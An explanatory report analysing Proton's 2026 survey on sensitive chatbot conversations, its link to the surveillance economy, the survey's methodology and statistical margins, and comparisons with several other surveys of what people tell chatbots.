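# Proton's 2026 survey on sensitive chatbot conversations and its warning about the surveillance economy

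## What Proton said, and the background needed to judge it

In November 2026 Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy company Proton, warned that artificial intelligence is worsening the surveillance economy. The term covers businesses that collect personal data and use it to predict and influence behaviour, mainly through advertising. In support, Auphan cited a finding that 66% of people who use AI chatbots have discussed at least one sensitive topic with one. The finding comes from a survey of about 4,000 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which Proton published on 24 September 2026. Chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that reply to messages in ordinary language. Sensitive topics are those on the survey's list, such as finances, mental health, sexual health or relationships.

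The 66% is a share of respondents who say they use AI chatbots, not of all adults. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. TechRadar's *We are telling AI chatbots our biggest secrets* gives 66% as the figure for British AI users, but puts it under a subheading about "two-thirds of Brits". Izaguirre (2026), in the Swiss newspaper Blick's *Deux utilisateurs sur trois confient leurs secrets à l'IA*, reports about two in three across the four countries, while Belfiore (2026), in *En France, 60% des utilisateurs de chatbots partagent leurs confidences*, puts France at 60%. Auphan's number therefore fits the British result and roughly fits the four countries together, but is too high for France.

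### Proton

Scientists who had met at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva, founded Proton in 2014, and the company is still based in the city. Its best-known products are Proton Mail, an email service that encrypts stored messages so that Proton cannot read them, and Proton VPN, which routes a customer's internet traffic through Proton's servers so that websites learn less about who is visiting and the customer's internet provider learns less about which sites they visit. Proton makes its money from subscriptions and offers free versions to attract users. Since 2024 its main shareholder has been a Swiss nonprofit, the Proton Foundation, whose mission, according to Proton's *Lumo* page, is to advance privacy and never make money from user data. Nonprofit ownership makes it harder for an advertising company to buy Proton, but Proton still has to win paying customers.

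Lumo is Proton's own chatbot and competes directly with the chatbots Auphan warned about. Proton markets it on privacy. On its web page for Lumo, Proton advertises zero-access encryption for saved chats, meaning that the company storing them cannot read them, and writes that "AIs from Big Tech are built on harvesting your data." TechRadar's article on the survey presented Lumo as a remedy for the distrust the survey measured. In early September, a few weeks before publishing the results, Proton also released AI Paper Trail, a free tool on Lumo's website that analyses a chat history exported from ChatGPT or Claude and shows how much it reveals.

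Auphan's background is in the same industry. Proton's author page *Raphael Auphan* lists him as a former chief executive of Qwant, a European search engine that markets itself on privacy, and as having held a leading role at Cosmian, a cryptography company. The warning also came at an awkward time for Proton. Cox (2026), in *Manifestos, Fear, and ‘Loser Thinking’*, had just reported that its chief executive, Andy Yen, was pushing engineers to build with AI despite their security concerns. ICTjournal's *Proton défend sa stratégie IA après une polémique sur ses méthodes* (2026) covered the company's defence and Yen's apology for some remarks.

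The warning may still be sincere, since Proton has acted on similar fears when its competitors were not the target. Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* reports that the company decided to put its server investments abroad because it feared that legal changes proposed by the Swiss government would lead to mass surveillance. Auphan's warning is about companies rather than states, but the decision suggests that Proton will accept some inconvenience for its position, although the decision also suits its brand.

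### The surveillance economy

The idea of a surveillance economy owes most to Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School. Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) traces the business model to Google in the years after the dot-com crash of 2000. Google's servers recorded how users spelled and phrased each search, when and where they made it, and which results they clicked. At first Google's engineers used this data to correct spelling and rank results better. Then, as investors pressed for a profit, the company began using it to estimate which advertisement a person was likely to click. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for data that a company collects beyond what it needs to improve the service. Google's revenue rose from about $86 million in 2001 to about $3.2 billion in 2004.

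In Zuboff's account, advertisers pay more for better predictions, which require more data and more kinds of it. Competition therefore pushes companies to collect data beyond searches, including location, purchases and talk in the home. It also gives them a motive to steer behaviour as well as forecast it, because they can predict behaviour most reliably when they help bring it about.

Personal data raises advertising revenue by helping platforms predict who will click. When someone opens a web page, software typically auctions the advertising space in the fraction of a second before the page loads. An advertiser who pays by the click values that space at the price of a click multiplied by the chance that the viewer will click. Suppose a lender will pay $2 for a click. If one viewer in a thousand clicks, showing the advertisement to a random person is worth 0.2 cents. Now suppose the platform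 uses profiling, which means inferring traits, interests or likely behaviour from a person's data, to find people of whom one in a hundred will click. Each showing is then worth 2 cents, ten times as much. The platform can sell access to these people without handing over their data, so a company can truthfully promise that it does not sell personal data while earning nearly all its revenue from profiles.

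Companies can also sell advertising without profiling users. A search engine can match an advertisement to the words of a query without keeping a record of who typed it. DuckDuckGo, an American search company that competes with Google on privacy, makes much of its money this way. An advertisement beside a chat therefore doesn't prove that the user is being profiled.

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital-rights campaigner, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes too much of the industry's boasting about its power to change minds, and that monopoly explains more of the harm. They disagree mostly about how much the companies can influence people. Few people dispute that the companies collect data and use it to make predictions, which is enough to support a warning like Auphan's.

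On its French-language site, Proton adopts Zuboff's vocabulary, accusing the largest technology companies of building AI to fit a business model of surveillance capitalism. A Wired article that Gondola reposted counts Yen among the industry's most influential voices equating AI with the invasion of privacy. It states the broadest version of that view, that surveillance supplied the data that made AI possible and AI now makes surveillance more powerful and more profitable. According to the article, AI improves online tracking and physical spying tools, sifts through huge stores of data, and encourages people to confide in a program that runs on a company's computers. Proton's survey is relevant only to the last of these. AI could worsen the surveillance economy even if nobody had ever told a chatbot a secret, for example by letting a data broker learn new things from ten years of old purchase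 records.

### How a chat differs from a search query

Someone worried about debt might type "debt consolidation loan rates" into a search engine. The search company learns that this person is interested in loans and can guess at the rest. The same person might tell a chatbot that they lost their job in March, owe £14,000 on two cards and have not told their partner, then ask which bill they can safely miss. A search engine works well enough with a few keywords, but a chatbot usually gives a more useful answer with more detail, so the user has a reason to supply causes, amounts, family circumstances and fears. The chatbot may also ask for whatever is missing.

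DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing chats as longer and more personal than searches, and more revealing of how a person thinks. DuckDuckGo also runs an AI chat service, so it has much the same stake in the point as Proton, though that gives little reason to doubt the claim about length.

Many chatbots also carry information from one session to the next. OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it in April 2025 so that the chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations more generally. Search engines keep histories too, but someone still has to infer facts about the user from the searches. A chatbot's memory can record such facts directly, for example that the user has two children, takes medication for anxiety or is looking for a new job. Much of the inference needed for profiling is then done before any advertiser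 is involved, as a by-product of making the chatbot more helpful.

In a survey experiment by Tran, Lu and colleagues at the University of Washington and Rutgers University, 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half said they had still discussed health topics, and over a third had discussed personal finances. The ratings are evidence of how people regard their chats, but not necessarily of what the chats contain.

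Search histories can also be intimate, so the contrast between chatbots and search is easy to overstate. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches made over a few months by about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of the users, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her queries. Chat messages also don't always describe the person who writes them. People ask on behalf of a friend, draft fiction, or type things to see how the program will respond, so a company that treated every message as a fact about its author would be badly wrong about some people.

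### The warning as an argument

Auphan's figure is about users and the conclusion is about an industry. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

1. People tell chatbots intimate things.
2. The companies that run the chatbots keep what people tell them and use it.
3. This use adds to the profiling that already existed.

If all of these factual claims are true, AI is worsening the surveillance economy. Researchers can test each claim separately, and some may be true and others false.

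The 66% figure supports only the claim that people disclose intimate things. Researchers can check that claim against other surveys and against records of real chats, which do not depend on what respondents remember or are willing to admit. The exact percentage matters less than the headlines suggest, because the warning also depends on whether companies keep the chats. Even if the true share were 30%, chatbot companies would still receive intimate material from a great many people, and most of the warning would still apply. But if every company erased each chat as soon as the user closed the window, advertisers would have no chats to use afterwards, even if the share were 90%.

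Evidence of whether companies keep and use chats comes from privacy policies, default settings and court filings. A company may keep a conversation for years because a reviewer read it, yet never use it to choose an advertisement. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives examples of how long companies keep conversations, including after users delete them. Reviewed chats can stay on file for up to three years after deletion. In another case, a company may keep flagged content for up to two years, and its safety software's numerical scores for that content for seven.

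"Use" can also mean training, in which a company uses people's conversations to improve later AI models. This puts the data back into the product, much as Google once used misspelled searches to improve its spelling correction, so by Zuboff's definition the data is not yet surplus. People may still have good reasons to object to training. But Auphan's conclusion is about profiling, and evidence that a company trains on chats is not evidence that it profiles anyone.

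People may well confide in Lumo as freely as in ChatGPT, but Proton says that it keeps no logs, cannot read saved chats and trains no model on them. If those promises hold, people can share intimate details with a chatbot without supplying data to the surveillance economy. In that case, Auphan's complaint is about how particular companies run their chatbots, and judging it requires evidence about each company, and sometimes about each plan.

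The claim that chats add to existing profiling looks the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what companies already knew. An advertising platform that has already marked someone as short of money gains little from one more conversation about debt. A person who asks ChatGPT about a rash instead of searching Google is also telling a different company, and may not be disclosing much more overall. But the chat includes reasons and circumstances that the search lacked, and the company receiving it may now have a commercial use for them. ChatGPT carried no advertising until February 2026, when, as IAPP reports, OpenAI began testing advertisements for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans, with personalisation switched on by default. Testing the claim now requires finding out what data that personalisation uses, and how much of it advertisers could not already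 have bought elsewhere.

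## How the survey was done and what it found

Auphan's evidence that people tell chatbots intimate things is a single percentage from Proton's survey, the share of AI users who had discussed at least one topic on a list. Someone who once asked a chatbot about changing careers therefore counts the same as someone who has described their depression to it every night for a year. How informative the figure is depends on which topics Proton listed and who answered.

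### The design

Izaguirre does not give the polling company, the sample in each country, the weighting or the wording of the questions. News stories usually omit such details, so their absence doesn't show that Proton withheld them. The survey may have taken place in July and August 2026, because both months appear among the keywords of the web portal freenet's German news story about it, *Viele Nutzer vertrauen KI-Chatbots intime Themen an* (2026).

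The question's wording probably matters most. Izaguirre writes in French that users had at some point "abordé", or brought up, a sensitive subject. If Proton's question was that broad, it covered people who asked how pensions work or how to help a friend through a divorce. A narrower question, such as whether respondents had told a chatbot something about their own health, would probably have produced a lower percentage. The period matters too, because asking whether people have ever done this includes those who did it once, three years ago. Asking about the past month would come closer to measuring a habit.

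Pollsters weight answers to correct for a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. If women are half the population but 40% of the sample, each woman's answer counts as 1.25 answers and each man's as about 0.83. A survey of four countries also needs a rule for combining their results. The United States had a quarter of the weight in the combined figure if Proton counted each country equally, or about 60% if it weighted them by population.

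It is also unclear whether all 4,000 respondents used AI. Proton may have recruited only chatbot users, or it may have recruited about 1,000 adults in each country and asked only the chatbot users among them about topics. In the second case, the British figure of 66% might be based on 700 people or fewer.

DuckDuckGo published more than Proton did about the methods behind its own survey on chatbots and privacy. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, called DuckDuckGo's note on methods unusually detailed for research commissioned by a vendor. DuckDuckGo disclosed that it had not weighted the results, gave a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points for the full sample and about 6 points for adults aged 18 to 24, and warned that some results covered only the people who had answered an open-ended question. If Proton published the same details, readers could replace most of the assumptions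 in the calculations below with real numbers.

### Results by country

The 66% figure is for Britain. It may also be the exact figure for the four countries combined, which the press reported as "two in three". The French figure was lower, at 60%.

Izaguirre gives no separate percentages for Germany or the United States, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The British and French figures add up to 126, so if Proton counted the four countries equally, a combined figure of exactly 66% would mean that Germany and the United States averaged 69%. That average would be 67% if the combined figure were 65%, and 71% if it were 67%. If Proton instead weighted the countries by population, a combined 66% would mean about 67% for Germany and the United States together. In each case, at least one of the two came out above Britain, so Auphan's number doesn't look like the highest result picked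 from four.

The most common topic also differed by country. According to Izaguirre, it was mental health in Germany, careers in the United States, and finances and savings in France. These rankings are hard to interpret without percentages, because a top topic could lead the next by a wide margin or by a single point. A topic that ranked second in one country could also have been more common there than in a country where it ranked first.

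The rankings show that Proton's list was wider than Auphan's warning suggests. In November, the examples given with the 66% figure were finances, sexual health and relationships. The list also included mental health, which is at least as intimate, and careers, which are often less so. Many people would ask a chatbot to improve a job application without feeling they had confided in it. Others might tell it that they are about to be dismissed, or that they want to leave before their employer finds out about an illness. If the survey offered only a general item about careers, both groups would have ticked it.

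EU and UK data-protection laws give stricter protection to "special category data", which includes data on health and sex life but not finances or ordinary career questions. The legal category isn't a good measure of how private something feels, since a chat about debt can be more damaging in the wrong hands than one about hay fever. But the 66% cannot be the share of AI users who have given a chatbot specially protected data, because it also includes people who discussed only money or work.

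Another of Proton's findings suggests that milder topics account for a good part of the 66%. Izaguirre reports that people still prefer to confide in friends and family about the most intimate subjects, while AI is gaining ground in areas such as financial advice and career questions. If the 66% mostly reflects financial and career chats, it is weaker evidence that people tell chatbots their secrets than the headlines implied.

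### Trust, worry and willingness to share

Fewer than one in five people told Proton that they trust AI companies with their sensitive data. Izaguirre calls the combination of low trust and frequent disclosure a paradox. Of every 100 AI users, 66 have discussed a sensitive topic and at most 20 trust the companies. Even if all 20 are among the 66, the other 46 have discussed a sensitive topic without trusting the company that received it. The true number is probably higher, because some people who trust AI companies will never have brought up anything sensitive. Some of the people counted as not trusting the companies may simply have had no opinion.

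TechRadar reports that 64% of respondents fear that companies will use their chats to profile them, and sees a massive contradiction between this and the 66% who have discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot. If both percentages describe the same British AI users, between 30% and 64% are worried and have also discussed a sensitive topic. The lower figure assumes that all of the 36% who are not worried have discussed one. Proton could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the percentage who did both. Even then, the order of events would matter, because a person who talked to a chatbot about their marriage in 2024 and began to worry about profiling in 2026 has not contradicted themselves.

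The 64% may also depend on how Proton asked the question. People choose a concern more often when a pollster offers it than when they have to think of it themselves. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of voters chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to them when it was on a list, but only 35% named it when the question was open-ended. DuckDuckGo asked people to name their biggest privacy concern about AI in their own words. If Proton instead asked whether respondents were worried about profiling, then most people dislike the idea once someone raises it, but fewer may have had it in mind while typing to a chatbot.

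About half of the respondents said they would be more inclined to share sensitive information if companies guaranteed not to train AI models on their conversations. They were predicting their own behavior, and agreeing committed them to nothing. The guarantee also covers only training, so a company could keep it and still use chats to choose advertisements. Proton could have tested the idea better by randomly dividing respondents into two groups, telling only one that a chatbot does not train on chats, and asking both how willing they were to discuss the same topics with it. The difference between the groups would estimate the effect of the guarantee. The answers would still be predictions, but respondents would not have to compare how they would act with and without the guarantee.

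### AI users and all adults

Proton's British figure of 66% applies to AI users, so TechRadar's "two-thirds of Brits" would be right only if everyone in Britain used AI. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half use it every week. If Proton's AI users were the same people as these weekly users, the finding would apply to about 33% of British adults (66% of 50%).

Proton may have used a looser definition. Someone who has tried ChatGPT twice might reasonably say they use AI chatbots. If 70% of British adults qualified, about 46% of all adults would have discussed a sensitive topic. But occasional users have had fewer chances to bring up anything sensitive, so a looser definition would probably also lower the percentage among users. Multiplying the 66% from one survey by the highest available estimate of AI use from another therefore wouldn't give a reliable figure.

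The percentage among AI users better shows how they typically behave, but the number of people matters more for Auphan's warning, and a third of British adults is still about 18 million.

The share of chatbot users who have discussed a sensitive topic can fall while the share of all adults who have done so rises. Imagine a town of 100 adults in which 50 use chatbots and 33 of those have discussed a sensitive topic. Twenty more adults then start using chatbots, mostly for recipes and travel plans, and 8 of them also bring up something sensitive. The share of users falls from 66% to 59% (41 of 70), while the share of all adults rises from 33% to 41%. National differences can arise in the same way. The French result might be lower than the British one because French users are more guarded, or because more of them are casual users, and the two percentages alone are not enough to distinguish these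 explanations.

### What a composite figure hides

A composite figure, the share of users who have discussed at least one topic on a list, depends on how common each topic is and how much the groups who discussed them overlap. Suppose a list has five topics, each discussed by 25% of users. If the same people discussed all five, the composite figure is 25%. The five percentages add up to 125%, so some people must have discussed more than one topic, and the composite figure can be as high as 100%. If the topics are independent, meaning that having discussed one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have discussed another, the chance of having discussed none is 0.75^5, or about 24%, and the composite figure is about 76%.

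Real topics probably overlap more than this. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has more chances to bring up both money and health, and someone willing to discuss one private matter with a machine is likely willing to discuss another. So if 25% of people discussed each of five topics, the share who discussed at least one would probably be below 76%.

By the same arithmetic, Proton's composite figure of 66% could come from five independent topics, each discussed by 19% of users, or from ten, each discussed by about 10%. With five topics, the share for the most common one could be anywhere from 13%, if the topics were equally common and nobody had discussed more than one, to 66%, if everyone who had discussed any topic had discussed that one. So two-thirds of AI users may have discussed something on the list even though only a small minority had discussed any particular topic. The 66%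 figure doesn't show how many people have told a chatbot about their sexual health.

Adding a mild topic can raise the total considerably. As an invented example, suppose that 50% of users have discussed at least one of finances, relationships, mental health and sexual health, and that Proton then adds careers, which 30% have discussed. If discussing careers is independent of discussing the other topics, the total rises to 65%. It would stay at 50% if everyone who had discussed careers had also discussed another listed topic, and reach 80% if none of them had. The choice of topics therefore deserves as much attention as the result. The most useful additional number would be the share of users who ticked only careers.

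Adding topics to the list can also raise a composite figure but can't lower it, so a survey with twelve topics will tend to find more disclosure than one with four, even among identical people. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness if the translations differ. A French item that named both finances and savings would count more people than an English one that mentioned only debt.

### How precise the numbers can be

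Pollsters question a few hundred or a few thousand people instead of millions, and the margin of error measures how much their result is likely to differ from the true share by chance. At the usual 95% level, the margin for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people who answered. For 66% of 1,000 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000), or about 2.9 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give a result within 2.9 points of the true share.

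Because n is under a square root, a pollster has to question four times as many people to halve the margin. Subgroups contain fewer people, so their results are much less certain than the results for everyone. DuckDuckGo's margin of 2.2 points is about what the formula gives for 2,000 people and a result of 50%. Its margin of 6 points for young adults corresponds to fewer than 300 people.

The next table applies the formula to Proton's results, using assumed numbers of AI users. If the roughly 4,000 respondents were split evenly, each country would have about 1,000. The smaller samples account for respondents who may not have used AI.

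| AI users in each country (assumed) | Margin on the British 66% | 95% range for the gap between Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | 1.8 to 10.2 points |
| 700 | ±3.5 points | 1.0 to 11.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.2 points | 0.0 to 12.0 points |

The gap between two countries is less certain than either country's result, because chance can push one result up and the other down. With 1,000 users in each country, the observed gap of 6 points is compatible with a true gap of roughly 2 to 10 points. The two countries probably differ, but the difference could be trivial or substantial. With 500 users in each, chance alone could almost account for the whole gap. Weighting generally widens these ranges because some respondents count more than others. If weighting raised the variance by half, which is not unusual, the margin of error for 1,000 people would grow from 2.9 points to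 about 3.6.

Sampling error matters most for the closest result in the coverage. Izaguirre writes that the gap between trust in humans and trust in AI as sources of advice is narrowing, and gives the figures as 38% and 40%. Humans come first in that sentence, so probably 38% trust humans and 40% trust AI. But the word order is the only evidence for this, and a narrowing gap would more naturally mean that trust in AI is still lower but rising toward trust in humans.

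If all 4,000 respondents answered one question in which they could choose humans or AI, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.7 points. The 2-point lead could then be a true lead of nearly 5 points or no lead at all, so the result is most fairly described as a tie. To show that the gap is narrowing, Proton would need an earlier survey with the same question, and Izaguirre does not mention one.

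### Errors that a larger sample would not fix

The formula assumes that the pollster chose people at random from everyone the result is meant to describe. Companies usually commission surveys like Proton's from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Izaguirre does not say whether Proton used one. If it did, the margins in the table leave out errors that come from who joins a panel and how carefully they answer. The American Association for Public Opinion Research warns against treating such samples as random.

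People who answer online surveys for money presumably spend more time online than most, and may also use chatbots more. Suppose that half of all AI users are heavy users, and that 80% of heavy users and 45% of light users have discussed a sensitive topic. The true share is then 62.5%, but if heavy users make up 60% of the panel, the survey result will be 66%. This 3.5-point error is larger than the sampling margin for 1,000 people, and surveying ten times as many members of the same panel would not reduce it. Weighting by age, sex and region would not reduce it either, unless heavy and light users differed in those respects.

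Careless answers would also tend to raise a composite figure. In 2020 Courtney Kennedy and colleagues at Pew found that between 4% and 7% of respondents from several opt-in sources in the United States gave bogus answers, and that these respondents tended to answer yes whatever the question. A person who decides at random whether to tick each of five boxes has a 97% chance of ticking at least one. If 5% of Proton's respondents did that, a true share of about 64.4% would be measured as 66%.

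Embarrassment biases the results in the other direction, because some people who have asked a chatbot about a sexual problem will not admit it even in an anonymous survey. Online questionnaires reduce this problem but do not remove it. In 2008 Frauke Kreuter and colleagues compared what graduates of an American university reported about their academic records with the university's files. Graduates were more willing to admit to poor grades in an online questionnaire than to a telephone interviewer, but some still concealed them. Forgetting has the same effect, especially when a question asks about anything a person has ever discussed.

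The published percentages don't show how far these errors cancel, but tests of other surveys give an idea of their usual size. In 2023, Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of Pew compared American online samples with reliable benchmarks, mostly from government surveys, on subjects such as health and household circumstances. Samples from opt-in panels were off by about 6 percentage points on average, roughly twice as much as samples from panels recruited at random by post. An error of up to 6 points in either direction would put the British share between 60% and 72%. Most AI users would still have discussed something on Proton's list, but the 6-point difference between Britain and France would be no larger than the typical error in a single result.

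## Other surveys of what people tell chatbots

Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, five other surveys asked people about personal conversations with chatbots. Their main results range from 31% to 63%, so Proton's 66% can look about right or about twice as high as it should be, depending on which survey is cited. Most of the spread comes from what the pollsters asked and whose answers they counted.

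### Secrets

DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults between 17 and 27 June 2026 through the online panel PureSpectrum. It reported that 32% of those who used AI had confided something to a chatbot that they had kept from a friend or parent, a colleague, or a doctor or therapist. The share was 56% among people who described themselves as AI enthusiasts, and DuckDuckGo began its headline with that figure.

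DuckDuckGo does not print the question and describes the result in more than one way, so it is unclear how secret something had to be to count. If keeping it from any one person on the list was enough, the test was easy to meet, since most people keep their medical worries from colleagues. But DuckDuckGo also writes of things "never shared with another person", which is much stricter. Someone who told a chatbot and a sister about a miscarriage, but not a colleague, would count only under the first reading.

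DuckDuckGo also found that 43% of AI users with children at home had confided in this way, compared with 25% of those without. Since the overall figure was 32%, about 39% of the AI users must have had children at home. Age may explain part of the gap, because adults without children at home include most retired people, and the Oxford survey described below found that older people confide in chatbots less. DuckDuckGo treats parents as a group prone to oversharing but does not compare them with other adults of the same age.

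Researchers at Elon University in North Carolina asked about secrets more directly. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 39% of 1,000 respondents said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. The respondents were not typical AI users, because all of them had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including personal advice, discussing feelings, company when lonely and romantic chat. The polling firm YouGov found them by interviewing 4,268 American internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026. The Center calls them "AI companion users" and says they make up 27% of adult internet users. The label somewhat overstates their use of AI for companionship, because one of the seven purposes was entertainment, which was also the most common at 66%. By comparison, 38% had sought advice on personal matters and 9% had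 used AI for romantic chat.

About one in ten American internet users (39% of 27%, or 10.5%) had told AI something they would not tell other people. DuckDuckGo's 32% is a share of AI users, so comparing the two requires converting the 10.5% to the same base. The Center reports how often its companion users turn to AI and what share of AI users at each frequency were companion users, from 66% of daily users to 30% of people who use it a few times a year. These figures imply that about 56% of internet users use AI at least a few times a year, so at least 19% of AI users (10.5 divided by 56) had told it a secret. The true share is probably higher, because YouGov asked only the 1,000 companion users. Someone who uses a chatbot for work and once asked it about an embarrassing symptom might not have been among them.

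The Center also asked what people discuss with AI but usually not with others. One respondent described hiding suicidal thoughts from a therapist for fear of being sent to hospital. Another had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson.

### Emotional support and personal advice

Two British surveys asked about emotional support, whether or not users had kept the matter from other people. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, matching the sample to the UK population by age, gender and region. They asked how often people used chatbots for five purposes, including personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. Of the respondents who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for such support occasionally or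 very often.

Another 24% chose "very rarely", and 45% chose "never". Proton counted everyone who had ever brought up a sensitive topic. By that measure, the Oxford figure is 55%.

Enock and Margetts also found that the odds of using a chatbot for support fell by about 26% with each decade of age and were about 32% lower for men than for other respondents. Education made no clear difference, although graduates used chatbots more for practical tasks.

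The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, surveyed 2,028 people in the UK. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary describes the 33% as "over a third".

The Oxford 31% is a share of weekly users, while the Institute's 33% is a share of everyone in its sample, including people who never use AI. Weekly users made up 68% of the Oxford sample, so the 31% is equivalent to about 21% of all respondents, or about 37% if weekly users who answered "very rarely" are included. On a comparable basis, the two surveys still roughly agree. They are not fully independent, since the Institute helped fund the Oxford research.

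The survey with the highest figures covered only young people. *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026) gives the full questions and results of the survey, which the polling company Ipsos BVA conducted for the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, and the health insurer Groupe VYV. Ipsos BVA questioned 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland between 9 and 26 January 2026. It asked whether they ever used AI for each of 16 purposes, four of which counted as intimate or personal. In France, 35% had sought advice from AI when stressed, 33% about problems with people close to them, 32% when feeling sad, angry or mentally unwell, and 26% about handling conflicts. Overall, 48% had done at least one of these.

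About 56% of all 3,800 respondents had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. The share was lowest in France, at nearly one in two, compared with 54% in Sweden, 62% in Ireland and 63% in Germany. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) understated the overall result by reporting the French figure as the figure for young people in Europe.

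### Comparing the surveys

The table gives each survey's main result, with Proton's British figure at the bottom.

| Survey | Sponsor | Whom the percentage covers | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo, June 2026 | DuckDuckGo, a privacy company | US adults who use AI | Telling a chatbot something withheld from people close to them or from professionals | 32% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | Elon University | US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, including entertainment | Telling AI things they would not tell other people | 39% |
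| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | University of Oxford, with public funding | UK adults who use chatbots at least weekly | Using them for personal and emotional support at least occasionally | 31% |
| UK AI Security Institute, published December 2025 | UK government | All UK adults | Using AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
| Ipsos BVA, January 2026 | CNIL and Groupe VYV | All French people aged 11 to 25 | Seeking at least one of four kinds of personal advice | 48% |
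| Proton, published September 2026 | Proton, a privacy company | UK adults who use AI | Discussing at least one sensitive topic | 66% |

The French data show how much these differences can change the percentages from a single survey. The 48% is a share of everyone aged 11 to 25. Ipsos BVA found that 86% of them used AI, and 55% of those users (475 of 859) had sought personal advice.

Ipsos BVA then asked the 859 users how often they talked to AI about their personal or intimate life or asked it for advice. Only 34% answered "never", so 66% did so at least sometimes. The match with Proton's British result is a coincidence, but the rise from 55% to 66% among the same people must come from the change in question. The later question mentioned advice in general and offered six frequencies besides "never", from several times a day to less than once a month.

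The share is much lower for secrets. Ipsos BVA asked the 475 people who had sought personal advice to tick the reasons that best explained it, and 35% ticked that they could talk about things they tell nobody. That is about 19% of young French AI users, the same as the minimum from the Elon survey. The 19% is also a minimum, because someone could have told a chatbot a secret without considering that a main reason for using it. So 66% of these users had talked to AI about their personal lives or asked it for advice, and perhaps a fifth or somewhat more had told it things they tell nobody. DuckDuckGo's 32% and Proton's 66% can therefore both be accurate.

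Ipsos BVA also measured how often people confide in AI, which Proton's composite figure doesn't cover. Of the young French users surveyed, 66% had talked to AI about their personal lives. Half of these (33% of all users) did so at least weekly, and 16% of all users did so daily. Confiding this often looks less common among British adults. In the UK AI Security Institute's survey, either a quarter or just over a third of the people who had used AI for emotional purposes did so at least weekly, depending on whether the 8% reported as weekly users includes the 4% who were daily users.

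The French results are also a real example of overlap between the items in a composite figure. CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026), a four-page summary of the Ipsos BVA results, gives the four French percentages and the total. In all, 48% of young people had sought at least one of the four kinds of advice, compared with the 78% expected if seeking each kind were independent of seeking the others. Those who had sought any had sought 2.6 of the four on average. Young people who ask a chatbot about one kind of trouble evidently tend to ask about others.

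Proton's topics probably overlap less than the French items, because money, careers and sexual health have less in common than stress and sadness do. The most common French item reached 35%, and the total was 48%. If Proton's topics overlapped as much, the most common one among British AI users would be at about 48%.

The total also depends on which items count as personal. Ipsos BVA classed career questions as study or work, whereas Proton's list of sensitive topics included careers. In France, 51% of young people had asked AI for ideas about their studies or career. If Ipsos BVA had counted this as personal, the French total would have been at least 51% and at most 86%, the share who use AI at all.

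Age is the main reason not to apply the French numbers to adults in general. Among 23- to 25-year-olds in France, 88% used AI and 61% had sought personal advice from it, or about 69% of users. Proton's result for French AI users, which Belfiore gives as 60%, is lower, which is expected if its sample included many people over 40.

### From AI users to all UK adults

The Oxford survey allows another estimate of the share of all UK adults who have discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot. Enock and Margetts found that 92.7% of their respondents had used a chatbot at least once. Multiplying Proton's 66% of AI users by this rate gives:

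66% × 92.7% = 61%

This assumes that Proton counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot as a user, that people who have tried one once or twice are as likely as daily users to have discussed a sensitive topic, and that the Oxford respondents use AI about as much as the public does.

The Oxford respondents almost certainly use AI more than the public does. Enock and Margetts warn that their survey overstates usage because they recruited through the online panel Prolific, whose members probably use the internet more than most people. In their sample, 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. They cite two lower estimates. A survey by Ipsos for the BBC, published in February 2026, found that 58% of people in the UK had used generative AI and 35% used it at least weekly. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 40% had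 used such a system.

The calculation gives 38% of all adults using the BBC's figure of 58%, or 26% using the older figure of 40%, but AI use has grown since then.

Treating occasional users like daily ones also raises the estimate. Suppose 66% is right for weekly users, and occasional users are half as likely to have discussed a sensitive topic. According to the BBC's figures, 35% of adults use AI weekly and another 23% use it less often. The share of all adults who have discussed a sensitive topic would then be 35% × 66% + 23% × 33%, or about 31%.

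A fair estimate therefore seems to be 30% to 40% of UK adults, or roughly 16 to 22 million people, rather than 61%. This range includes the 33% that follows from YouGov's finding that half of Britons use AI every week. It also includes the UK AI Security Institute's 33%, which doesn't depend on Proton's data. However, the Institute's figure covers only emotional purposes, and adding money and careers should raise it. Either the true share for Proton's whole list is near or above the top of the range, or the Institute's participants also use AI more than the public does.

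### Trust in the answers and trust in the company

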